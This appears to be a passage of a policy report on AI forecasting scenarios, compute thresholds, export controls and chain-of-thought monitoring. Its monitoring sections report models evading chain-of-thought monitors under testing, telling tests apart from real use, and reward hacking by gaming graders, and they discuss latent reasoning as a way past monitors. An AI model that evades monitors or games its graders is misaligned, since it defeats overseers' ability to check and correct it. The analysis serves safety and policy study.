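The task lengths start at about two hours in 2025. If they double every seven months, they reach about 565 hours by mid-2030, so the "days" in the table must be 24 hours long.

The figure in the OECD's stall scenario is already out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it in METR's tests one month after the OECD's evidence ends, and the best models have since reached a time horizon of about 16 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than the scenario describes.

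The word "or" in the third row matters most for the direction of research, because Progress Continues covers both a future of ever larger training runs and one where most progress comes from new algorithms. A minister deciding whether to approve more power stations for data centres would want to know which to expect.

Hobbs and colleagues say more about research directions in eight variants of the main scenarios. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, developers fail to solve continual learning. The score for knowledge, learning and memory falls from 4 to 3. The scores for problem solving and social interaction also fall by a point each, because both depend on remembering context. In the main version of Progress Continues, long context windows, databases and frequent retraining make up for most of this weakness. Only Progress Accelerates includes a breakthrough that lets systems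 learn continuously.

The scenarios discuss multimodal training mainly in connection with robots. Hobbs and colleagues describe multimodal models and world models as promising for machines that act in the physical world. The experts they interviewed disagreed about whether today's models could learn cause and effect from added sensor data or would need a new architecture. Two variants, Simple Robots and Digital-Only AI, show better and worse outcomes for physical skills, but neither depends on which side is right.

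### How the UK cut 32 combinations to five

The UK's first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is a good example of how planners turn many uncertainties into a few stories. The team consulted more than 70 experts and worked in four steps:

1. They listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
2. They gave each heading two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2^5, or 32, combinations.
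3. They compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the most diverse and interesting ones, and the team wrote full stories for the five winners.

In the third step, ruling out one pair of outcomes, such as high capability with low use, removes every combination that contains that pair. The other three headings have two possible outcomes each, so this removes eight of the 32 combinations. One mistaken judgement about which outcomes can occur together could eliminate a quarter of the possible futures. The vote in the fourth step also favoured interesting scenarios, which aren't necessarily the likely ones.

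This first set of scenarios treated compute needs as part of access. At one extreme, training needs a lot of compute and large companies control the best systems. At the other, training needs less compute and many small developers can take part. Two of the five scenarios had the highest capability score, but one had the highest access score and the other the lowest. A planner could therefore compare two futures with equally capable AI but very different developers.

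The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) removed that comparison. The team moved compute and other constraints into the capability heading and merged the two scenarios because they overlapped. They also separated job losses from adoption, which made six headings. The new scenarios have these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
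|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Take-Off is the only other scenario with top capability. In it, a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best systems.

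### New architectures arrive late in the UK scenarios

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In the slow one, progress falters because of compute constraints, the limits of current architectures and a shortage of specialised data. In the middle one, progress comes from scaling existing architectures, more efficient algorithms and better software around the models. The fast one adds automated AI research to these causes. None of the three begins with a successful new architecture, although automated researchers could presumably find one in Take-Off.

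Even on the slow trajectory, architecture matters in only one of the two scenarios. In Open Frontier, progress slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In Slow Burn, the slowdown suggests that AI needs a fundamentally new architecture, but the search for one is left to the outlook for 2040. Laboratories might then find designs "less reliant on scaling laws", and the breakthrough could surprise institutions.

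It is risky to assume that a major change of method will come only after 2030. The first UK set dates from January 2024, and about 14 months later reasoning models had spread across the industry. A new architecture would probably take longer, but four years is a long time in this field.

Continual learning is more advanced in the faster trajectories. AI systems have trouble retaining new skills in the slow trajectory, rely on stored knowledge and periodic retraining in the middle one, and learn continuously in the fast one. The supporting evidence includes multimodal data, synthetic data and training environments as ways to keep scaling after text runs short. The experiments by Tong and colleagues cast doubt on this for video, since adding it hardly improved their model's text predictions.

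Organisations that plan with these scenarios can easily leave out architecture altogether, as the Department of Health and Social Care did. According to the Government Office for Science, the department assumed that AI would be highly capable and tested its plans against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That is reasonable for a health service preparing for powerful AI, but the department left out Slow Burn, the only scenario in which the limits of today's architectures affect what happens.

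### A gamble on a new training method

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios based mainly on whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings.

One of them, Plateau, gives a new method a larger role than any scenario in the other two sets does. High-quality data runs short, and AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. By late 2026 progress has levelled off. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt to restart it, using five times more compute than any public model used and a new mix of next-word prediction and reinforcement learning.

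In the first ending, the new system is only slightly better. AI shares collapse, but people still benefit from cheaper and more specialised products. In the second, the method works. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn its secrets, and within four months another company releases a comparable model that anyone can download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

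The four-month delay is realistic, since o1 led the Epoch index for just over three months. But FrontierAI changes its method and increases its compute fivefold at the same time, so a reader can't tell which change produced the breakthrough. At the current growth rate, the industry would expect to add that much compute in a year anyway.

Events have also differed from those in Plateau, where the largest public models of mid-2026 have used well over 10^27 FLOP but improvement is slowing. The largest real training runs with public estimates have used about half of 10^27 FLOP, and the Epoch index was still rising quickly in September 2026. This is evidence against a plateau in 2026, though not against a later one.

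### Equal speed, different AI

Two futures can have equally capable AI at the same date and still need very different policies. Suppose the best system in each is as capable as one trained with today's methods and 100 times today's training compute.

In the first future, developers use 100 times as much compute as a frontier run uses today. If compute grows fivefold a year, they reach that level in 2.9 years. If the cost of a frontier run starts at $500 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, the run costs about $18 billion. In the second future, a new method has a compute multiplier of 100, so developers get the same result with only today's amount of compute. Because compute gets cheaper, this run would cost about $180 million by then. Very few companies could afford the first run, but many companies and most governments of rich countries could afford the second.

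The two futures in this comparison probably wouldn't stay equal, because large laboratories would also adopt the cheap method, spend $18 billion on it and pull ahead. The futures would stay equal only if investors stopped paying for huge runs or the new method gained little from extra compute. The Tiny Recursive Model is a small example of the second case, since a larger network did worse at Sudoku. A planner therefore needs to know how much a cheap method improves with more compute, as well as how much it costs.

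Equally capable systems can also be easier or harder to test, depending on whether they reason in words or in vectors and whether they keep learning after release.

The UK scenarios include some of these differences. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but different access scores, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. However, markets and politics cause these differences in access. The evidence behind the scenarios also includes the possibility that smaller models trained to reason could be easier to interpret, but no scenario explores a change of method that makes AI cheaper to build or easier to inspect.

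### Four scenarios based on the method

A signpost is an observation, chosen in advance, that should prompt planners to review their plans. The following set illustrates how they could put the method first.

| Scenario | Mechanism | First signpost | Second signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present approach continues | Larger training runs and more reinforcement learning keep improving transformers | Compute for the largest training runs grows at least fourfold in a year | In matched tests above 10^23 FLOP, no new design has a compute multiplier above 2 |
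| Leading labs absorb new methods | Labs add new methods to the models they already have | A leading lab sells a model that learns new skills from each customer's work and keeps its old ones | A second leading lab adopts the same method within six months |
| A new method needs far less compute | A new design or training objective learns much more from the same computation | Independent teams measure a compute multiplier of at least 10 at three or more model sizes | A small developer matches a leading model with 1 percent of its training compute |
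| Progress stalls | Text runs short, reinforcement learning nears its ceiling and nothing replaces them | The best score on the Epoch index rises by less than 3 points in 18 months | Two training runs with five times more compute than their predecessors bring little improvement on unfamiliar problems |

The first three scenarios could fit within the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, but they differ in how much electricity AI needs and how many organisations can build it. The evidence so far lies between the first and second. Laboratories have adopted reasoning training and hybrid attention, but nobody has shown a tenfold gain over the transformer on general text.

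Past events suggest some of the thresholds. Fourfold growth is the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the current trend, and six months is about how long o1's main competitors took to follow it. The stall must last 18 months because a shorter test could have given a false alarm in the year after GPT-4, when the Epoch index was flat. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the index should rise about 21 points in 18 months, so a rise of less than 3 would be a clear break from the trend.

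The small developer in the third row would also have to train its model without using a larger model's answers. Otherwise, the cheap model's abilities might come from the larger model's expensive training.

Some of these signposts will be hard to observe because closed laboratories rarely publish their designs or how they use compute. Outside measurements, such as Epoch AI's timing tests, can help, and a government could ask laboratories to share this information confidentially.

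### Why good stories can mislead

A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in a 1983 study. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 percent, even though the second scenario can't happen unless the first does.

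The hacking ending of Plateau has at least six steps: progress levels off, the new method works, rivals learn how it works, one of them releases a comparable model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it on a large scale. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, all six would have a 12 percent chance of happening. Many readers would probably guess higher, because each step follows naturally from the last.

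A scenario can be useful even if its exact story never comes true. A hospital whose computers would fail in that ending would probably fail in many other kinds of cyberattack too, so planners can use the scenario to look for weaknesses. Scenarios are much less useful for deciding how much to spend on each danger, because that decision depends on probabilities.

Neither the OECD nor the UK set gives probabilities for its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence was too uncertain to assign them, although most of the performance levels their experts expected in 2030 matched the Progress Slows or Progress Continues scenario. Without probabilities, readers may treat every scenario as equally likely. In the UK set, that would mean a 40 percent chance of a slowdown and a 20 percent chance of a take-off, only because the team wrote two slow scenarios and one fast one out of five.

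Agreement between the sets is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Government Office for Science thanks Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, among the outside experts who gave advice or review, and both teams relied heavily on data from METR and Epoch AI. If neither set has a scenario in which a new architecture speeds up progress before 2030, shared sources and assumptions may be part of the reason.

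## Laws and safety methods that assume today's designs

Like the published scenarios, many of the rules and safety checks already in use don't account for the choice of research direction. They assume that a dangerous model takes a lot of compute to train, that it stays the same after testing, that people can read its reasoning, and that tools for examining one kind of network will work on the next. A new direction could undermine any of these assumptions.

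### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing them for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above that threshold must publish transparency reports. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

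Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train with today's methods, five times the EU threshold. A method with a compute multiplier of 10 would produce an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, so the presumption would no longer apply. A model that now takes 5 × 10^26 operations would need only 5 × 10^25 and fall below California's threshold.

No research direction has shown a tenfold gain in compute efficiency on general text, but smaller gains add up. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes between seven months and just over two years. The largest laboratories would probably use the savings to train more capable models and stay above the compute threshold. Smaller developers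 could fall below it, and many of them would also be under California's revenue threshold.

Compute still has practical advantages as a trigger. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that regulators can count and detect it, suppliers can deny access to it, and few companies make the chips. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test.

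The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute predicts danger poorly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Reasoning models have strengthened her case. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the EU threshold ignores inference, and suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But users decide how long a model works on a problem, so a model has no single figure for inference compute.

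Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful only for a first screening. That seems right, because they save regulators from examining thousands of small models, but regulators also need the power to act on a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it had not committed to an update as of an April report (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The legislature would then have to make any change.

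Even updating the threshold quickly can't solve the whole problem. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would catch the efficient model in the example, but also much weaker models trained in the old way.

Direct tests of capability avoid this difficulty because they measure what a model can do, however its developer trained it. The AI Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, already call for benchmarks alongside the threshold. Tests need skilled staff, and they give less warning than a compute count because they need a finished model. They can also miss abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

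### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls also depend on powerful models needing many chips. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would take about 290 days to perform 10^25 operations. With a compute multiplier of 10, 100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. They would draw about 70 kilowatts, less than many office buildings. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, making controls on compute infeasible.

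The controls could still preserve a lead. If both countries have the new method, the one with ten times as many chips has ten times the effective compute. Its lead would disappear only if the other country found the method first and kept it secret.

A country's chip supply also limits how many copies of a model it can run and how long each copy can reason. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported 4:1 ratio of inference compute to training compute. Because reasoning models use more inference compute, they make the controls more effective in one respect, but hybrid attention weakens the controls by reducing the memory each long conversation needs. Kimi K3's scores show that the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. Outsiders don't know which chips Moonshot used, so they can't tell how much of that result came from efficient design.

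If training needed only small clusters, governments could monitor the use of models instead, for example by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell or use, but none was adequate against a capable state running its own systems. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than recording large training runs does.

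### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers now test a model with frozen weights and then release the same weights. With continual learning, the test results would apply only to the weights the model started with. If a company updated a separate copy for each of 10,000 customers every night, it would create 3.65 million versions a year.

California's rule of counting compute from later modifications towards a model's total would be little help. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a dangerous change might add very little to the total. Routine updates would also slowly push a harmless model towards the threshold.

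Running a short test after every update instead would not rule out rare failures. If a version passes all 300 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure for each version, or 110 billion prompts a year for all the versions in the example.

A developer could save money by testing only a sample of versions, but might miss a customer's copy that had learned something dangerous. Testers could also test the learning process itself by giving copies of the model misleading or malicious material and measuring how far their behaviour shifts, although they couldn't anticipate everything users might teach the model.

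Limits outside the model would be more durable. Ansari found that fine-tuning can remove safeguards trained into a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can remain in place. For example, a rule that stops an agent from making payments doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. But it also blocks legitimate payments and can't stop the agent from giving harmful advice.

Agents that keep notes already weaken the assumption, even when their weights are frozen. Testing an agent before it has any notes may not show how it will behave after six months of taking them.

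### Reading a model's reasoning

Some developers use a second AI system to read a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written intermediate steps) and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from rival companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, explains why this can work.

While a transformer processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To send the result of a long calculation back to the first layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it again. The model therefore has to do some of its reasoning on difficult problems in text, which people can usually understand because the model learned from human writing. In this reasoning, models that exploited flaws in their training have written phrases such as "Let's hack".

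Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. A model may be able to do an easy but harmful task without writing anything down, and more reinforcement learning could make its text harder to follow. They also warn that firm commitments to preserve readable reasoning could rule out better safety methods, such as training a model to reason more safely.

OpenAI's assessment became less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as a safety advantage. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade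 the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and saw no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. But the decline seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that this model is even better at evading monitors in some tests.

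Models could also become harder to monitor without a new architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining helps models reason without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

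Latent reasoning would go further by keeping intermediate steps in vectors. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Astra already uses a looped design in part of its network. Suppose a looped model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them four times. It can then perform 220 layers of computation between written tokens, instead of 100. A model that reasoned entirely in vectors would not need to write anything before its answer.

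Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, says the company limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several experts in Kahn's article worried more that competitors would copy the technique and take it further. Competitors would have a strong commercial reason to do so, because looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power in studies Kahn cites.

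Developers could at least measure how much harder a model's reasoning is becoming to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-run measures of whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Training may also reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that was informative about their own output. This improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, but the method requires models that write out their reasoning.

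*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate latent reasoning from vectors into text. The translation would be hard to check, because a fluent account of the model's reasoning could still be wrong. The roadmap also recommends testing which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing its reasoning down. These tests could show where it is unsafe to rely on monitoring, but they would not replace it.

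Monitoring an agent's actions works with any architecture. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. If an agent deliberately planted a fault in a program, the change might look like an ordinary edit, but its written reasoning might reveal the intention.

### Looking inside a different architecture

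Developers may also be able to look for warning signs in a model's internal vectors. OpenAI is investigating this method, called activation monitoring, according to *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* in the Financial Express. Activation monitoring is part of interpretability, the study of how a network represents information and reaches its answers. Researchers developed most current interpretability tools for transformers, so a switch to another architecture could make them less useful.

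Tests on state-space models are fairly encouraging. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried three tools on Mamba and RWKV, another model with a fixed-size memory. One steers a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal ones, and another reads the model's prediction as it develops at each layer. The third is a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal vectors, which they used to recover correct answers from models trained to give false ones. Most of these tools worked, and the researchers improved some of them by using the models' compressed state.

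In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau also found that Mamba recalled facts in much the same places as a transformer of similar size. They could edit those facts with an existing method, but they had to adapt a technique that blocks attention between chosen tokens, because Mamba doesn't use attention.

Small differences between designs can also cause a tool to give wrong results. *Towards Universality* (2024), by Junxuan Wang and colleagues, compared internal features in Mamba and a transformer and found that most were similar. But Mamba wrote information about one token into its state at the position of the next, so a tool applied only to the original position could miss it.

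These language models had a few billion parameters at most, so the results may not hold for a large hybrid such as Kimi K3. The tools may transfer less well to other research directions. In a looped model, the same layer may do different work on each pass, so a probe might need separate training for every pass. V-JEPA 2 predicts features of a scene instead of words, so a tool that turns internal vectors into likely next words can't be used on it.

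Researchers can retrain probes for a new architecture, but they need examples in which they already know whether the model is being honest. A probe trained on simple, deliberately induced lies could miss subtler deception. Behavioural tests work on any design and don't require access to the model's internal vectors, but they can't reveal a harmful tendency the model doesn't show during the test.

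## How planners can hedge across research directions

A government that suspects its compute thresholds won't stay useful has to decide what to add to them before anyone knows which research direction will succeed. Laboratories, research funders and safety teams face similar choices. Several planning methods can help, and they differ mainly in how much planners need to know about each direction's chance of success.

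*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. All three conditions apply to AI. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will be enough, survey forecasts differ by decades, and some people hope for the rapid progress that others fear.

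### Expected cost and regret in a worked example

Suppose a government can rely on rules triggered by training compute, add a programme that tests models' capabilities directly, or wait. The figures below are invented and combine money spent, benefits lost and harm done, so lower is better. Regret, shown in brackets, is how much worse a policy does than the best policy in the same future.

| Policy | Present approach continues | Low-compute method succeeds | Progress stalls | Largest regret |
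|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-based rules only | 2 (0) | 10 (6) | 4 (4) | 6 |
| Rules plus capability testing | 4 (2) | 4 (0) | 5 (5) | 5 |
| Waiting | 9 (7) | 9 (5) | 0 (0) | 7 |

Compute-based rules are cheap as long as dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. If a low-compute method succeeds, the government pays for the rules and still misses dangerous models, so it does even worse than if it had waited. Testing works in both cases but wastes money if AI progress stalls.

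Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks rules plus testing, and it needs no probabilities.

Expected cost does need them. It multiplies the cost in each future by that future's probability and adds up the results. If the chance of a stall is 20 percent and the chance of a successful low-compute method is p, the expected costs are:

Rules only: 2·(0.8 − p) + 10·p + 4·0.2 = 2.4 + 8p

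Rules plus testing: 4·0.8 + 5·0.2 = 4.2

Waiting: 9·0.8 = 7.2

Compute-based rules alone are therefore cheapest only if p is below 22.5 percent. Ministers who disagree about whether p is 30 or 60 percent can still agree to pay for testing. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of check on how far the probabilities would have to move to change the conclusion.

The chance of a stall matters less here. The 22.5 percent threshold rises to 25 percent if a stall is impossible and falls to 20 percent if the chance of a stall is 40 percent. Waiting can have the lowest expected cost only if a stall is more likely than not.

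The costs matter more, as the next table shows. Its last column gives a threshold for the chance of a low-compute method. Below that threshold, rules alone have a lower expected cost than rules plus testing. The chance of a stall is again 20 percent.

| Change to the example | Largest regret: rules only | Largest regret: with testing | Minimax regret picks | Threshold for expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
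| None | 6 | 5 | Testing | 22.5 percent |
| Testing costs 7 in a stall instead of 5 | 6 | 7 | Rules only | 27.5 percent |
| Rules only cost 8 with a low-compute method instead of 10 | 4 | 5 | Rules only | 30 percent |
| Same as the row above, but waiting is not an option | 4 | 2 | Testing | 30 percent |

The last two rows show a strange property of minimax regret. Removing the option to wait reverses the choice between the other two policies, even though the government was never going to wait. This happens because regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available, and in a stall the best policy was waiting.

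The rule is also easy to manipulate. A company that dislikes testing only has to persuade officials that testing would cost 7 in a stall. Lempert and colleagues list this among the faults that the statistician Leonard Savage found in 1950, along with oversensitivity to unlikely disasters. A view also counts the same however many people hold it.

Minimax regret works best as a rough guide when the parties can't agree on probabilities and at least one policy has a tolerable worst case. Expected cost suits decisions that an organisation makes often, such as which small experiments to repeat at a larger scale, because the organisation can check its own records to see how often they succeed.

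The probabilities used in a single national decision about AI are mostly judgement, and even good forecasters can be biased. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters kept underestimating progress, even in the second year. A government that used similarly biased forecasts might rely on compute-based rules for too long.

### Robust decision making

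Three futures are too few to reveal most of the ways a plan could fail. The method that Lempert and colleagues propose, robust decision making, uses a computer to examine hundreds to millions. A robust plan is one that does reasonably well compared with its alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of the different people affected. The analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. Analysts list the available policies, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the possible relationships between them.
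2. A computer model combines these into a large set of futures and calculates each policy's regret in each one.
3. The analysts choose a policy that seems robust, and the computer searches for futures in which it does badly.
4. The analysts change the policy to deal with those failures, then run the search again.

In the worked example, the search would find that testing does worst in a stall, so the government could add a clause that cuts the programme to a small core team after 18 months without progress. If that reduced the cost in a stall from 5 to 4, the largest regret would also fall to 4. The next search might find a future in which progress stalls for two years and then resumes, which would be a reason to keep the core team.

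*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives a similar example from climate policy, a "safety valve" that keeps emissions falling without letting the cost rise too far. When the 2003 study applied the method to sustainable development over a century, no fixed strategy was robust, and the most promising strategies adapted to new information.

The method suits large decisions with many interacting uncertainties, such as how many power stations to build for data centres. Its main weakness for AI is that it needs a simulation that can generate a wide enough range of futures. If every simulated future assumes that people can read an AI model's reasoning, planners won't learn what happens when people can't, however many simulations they run. Lempert and colleagues therefore advise including doubtful futures at first and removing them later if they prove implausible.

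The UK government's five scenarios offer a simpler version. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of them so that departments could test their own policies in each one. A department could make a regret table with the scenarios as columns, but it would need to add one for a future in which a new method sharply reduces the need for compute, because none of the five includes this.

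### Adaptive pathways

A plan that changes over time needs the next step ready before the current one fails. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for this and demonstrates it on water management in the Netherlands. For each action, planners estimate a "sell-by date", the point at which it will no longer meet the plan's objectives. They then draw a map, like a metro map, of the actions that could follow and the routes each choice would close.

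In the Dutch example, the existing system was likely to meet its targets for about 30 years, and improvements could add about 10 more. To prevent floods, planners could let the level of the IJsselmeer, a large lake, rise with the sea or hold it steady with big pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out storing extra fresh water by raising the lake. A planner thinking only about floods could easily miss this without the map. Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions and present the case only as an illustration.

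By the same reasoning, AI regulators have little time to update compute thresholds. If a dangerous ability now takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train, published estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that it will take less than 10^25 in five to 18 months, and a threshold set at that level would then miss it. A legislature can rarely write a replacement that fast, so the original law would have to include the next step.

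Pathways work best when planners have a clear objective and get warning early enough to change course. They work less well if a method's success stays secret, or if the parties disagree about what counts as failure. It is also hard to prove that such plans do better than simpler ones, because the two can't be tried under the same conditions. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects planning methods in general.

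### The price of keeping an option open

Governments can also make small preparations now so that they can act quickly later. In the worked example, the government could start with compute-based rules, pass a law that allows testing and train a small team, but expand the programme only when a signpost appears. Suppose this preparation adds 0.5 to the cost of the rules if the present approach continues or progress stalls. If a low-compute method succeeds, the total cost is 6, because testing starts late.

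This standby policy costs 2.5, 6 and 4.5 in the three futures, so its largest regret is 4.5, slightly less than for full testing from the start. If the chance of a stall is 20 percent, the standby policy also has the lowest expected cost when the chance of a low-compute method is between 11 and 37 percent.

But the advantage depends on officials noticing the signpost. If they miss it, standby costs 10.5 with a low-compute method, and the regret is 6.5. When the chance of a low-compute method is 22.5 percent, standby beats full testing only if officials have at least about a 50 percent chance of noticing the signpost in time. The option to act later is worth most when preparation is cheap, the warning is reliable and a short delay does limited harm.

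In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply a similar principle to national security. They want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down. However, Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice or pass it to somebody else.

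### RAND's advice and its indicators

Several American groups have looked for "no-regret" policies. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies and ends with several no-regret steps. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed others. "Low-regret" would be a more accurate term, because a policy has no regret only if it is the best choice in every future, and even a useful testing programme costs money if progress stalls.

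Sarma and colleagues give the fullest advice, in the RAND study that language models mainly drafted under human direction. They recommend technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, trend tracking, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to stay useful even if a new paradigm replaces today's methods, because none depends on a particular architecture.

This mostly holds for people and institutions, but less so for their tools. A team that relies on reading chains of thought would have to find another way to monitor a model that reasons in vectors instead of text.

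Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume that powerful AI will arrive soon, while waiting to see how jobs change assumes that there will be time to respond. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions openly and review them as evidence arrives. They also recommend different timing for different kinds of policy:

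| Policy area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, found before release | A model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Innovation | Nothing; support should be continuous | Research and training take years, and stopping and starting is expensive |
| Labour | Measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity | These can be observed, but benefit and retraining systems must exist beforehand |

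The continuous support for research in the row on innovation doesn't have to extend to each direction, so a funder should still be able to drop a direction that fails its tests.

Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help, or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI systems cross them.

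Haasnoot and colleagues instead use triggers to start an action that planners have agreed on beforehand. The better choice depends on how harmful a delay or a false alarm would be. A laboratory could automatically suspend an agent's internet access after a serious warning, because it can restore access the next day. Before rewriting a law, a government should use a signpost to start a review with a fixed deadline.

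RAND's indicators show why automatic responses are risky. Its table, from early 2026, places models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But another chapter of the same study reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by 20 February, above the human average. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95 percent on that test. It had also scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

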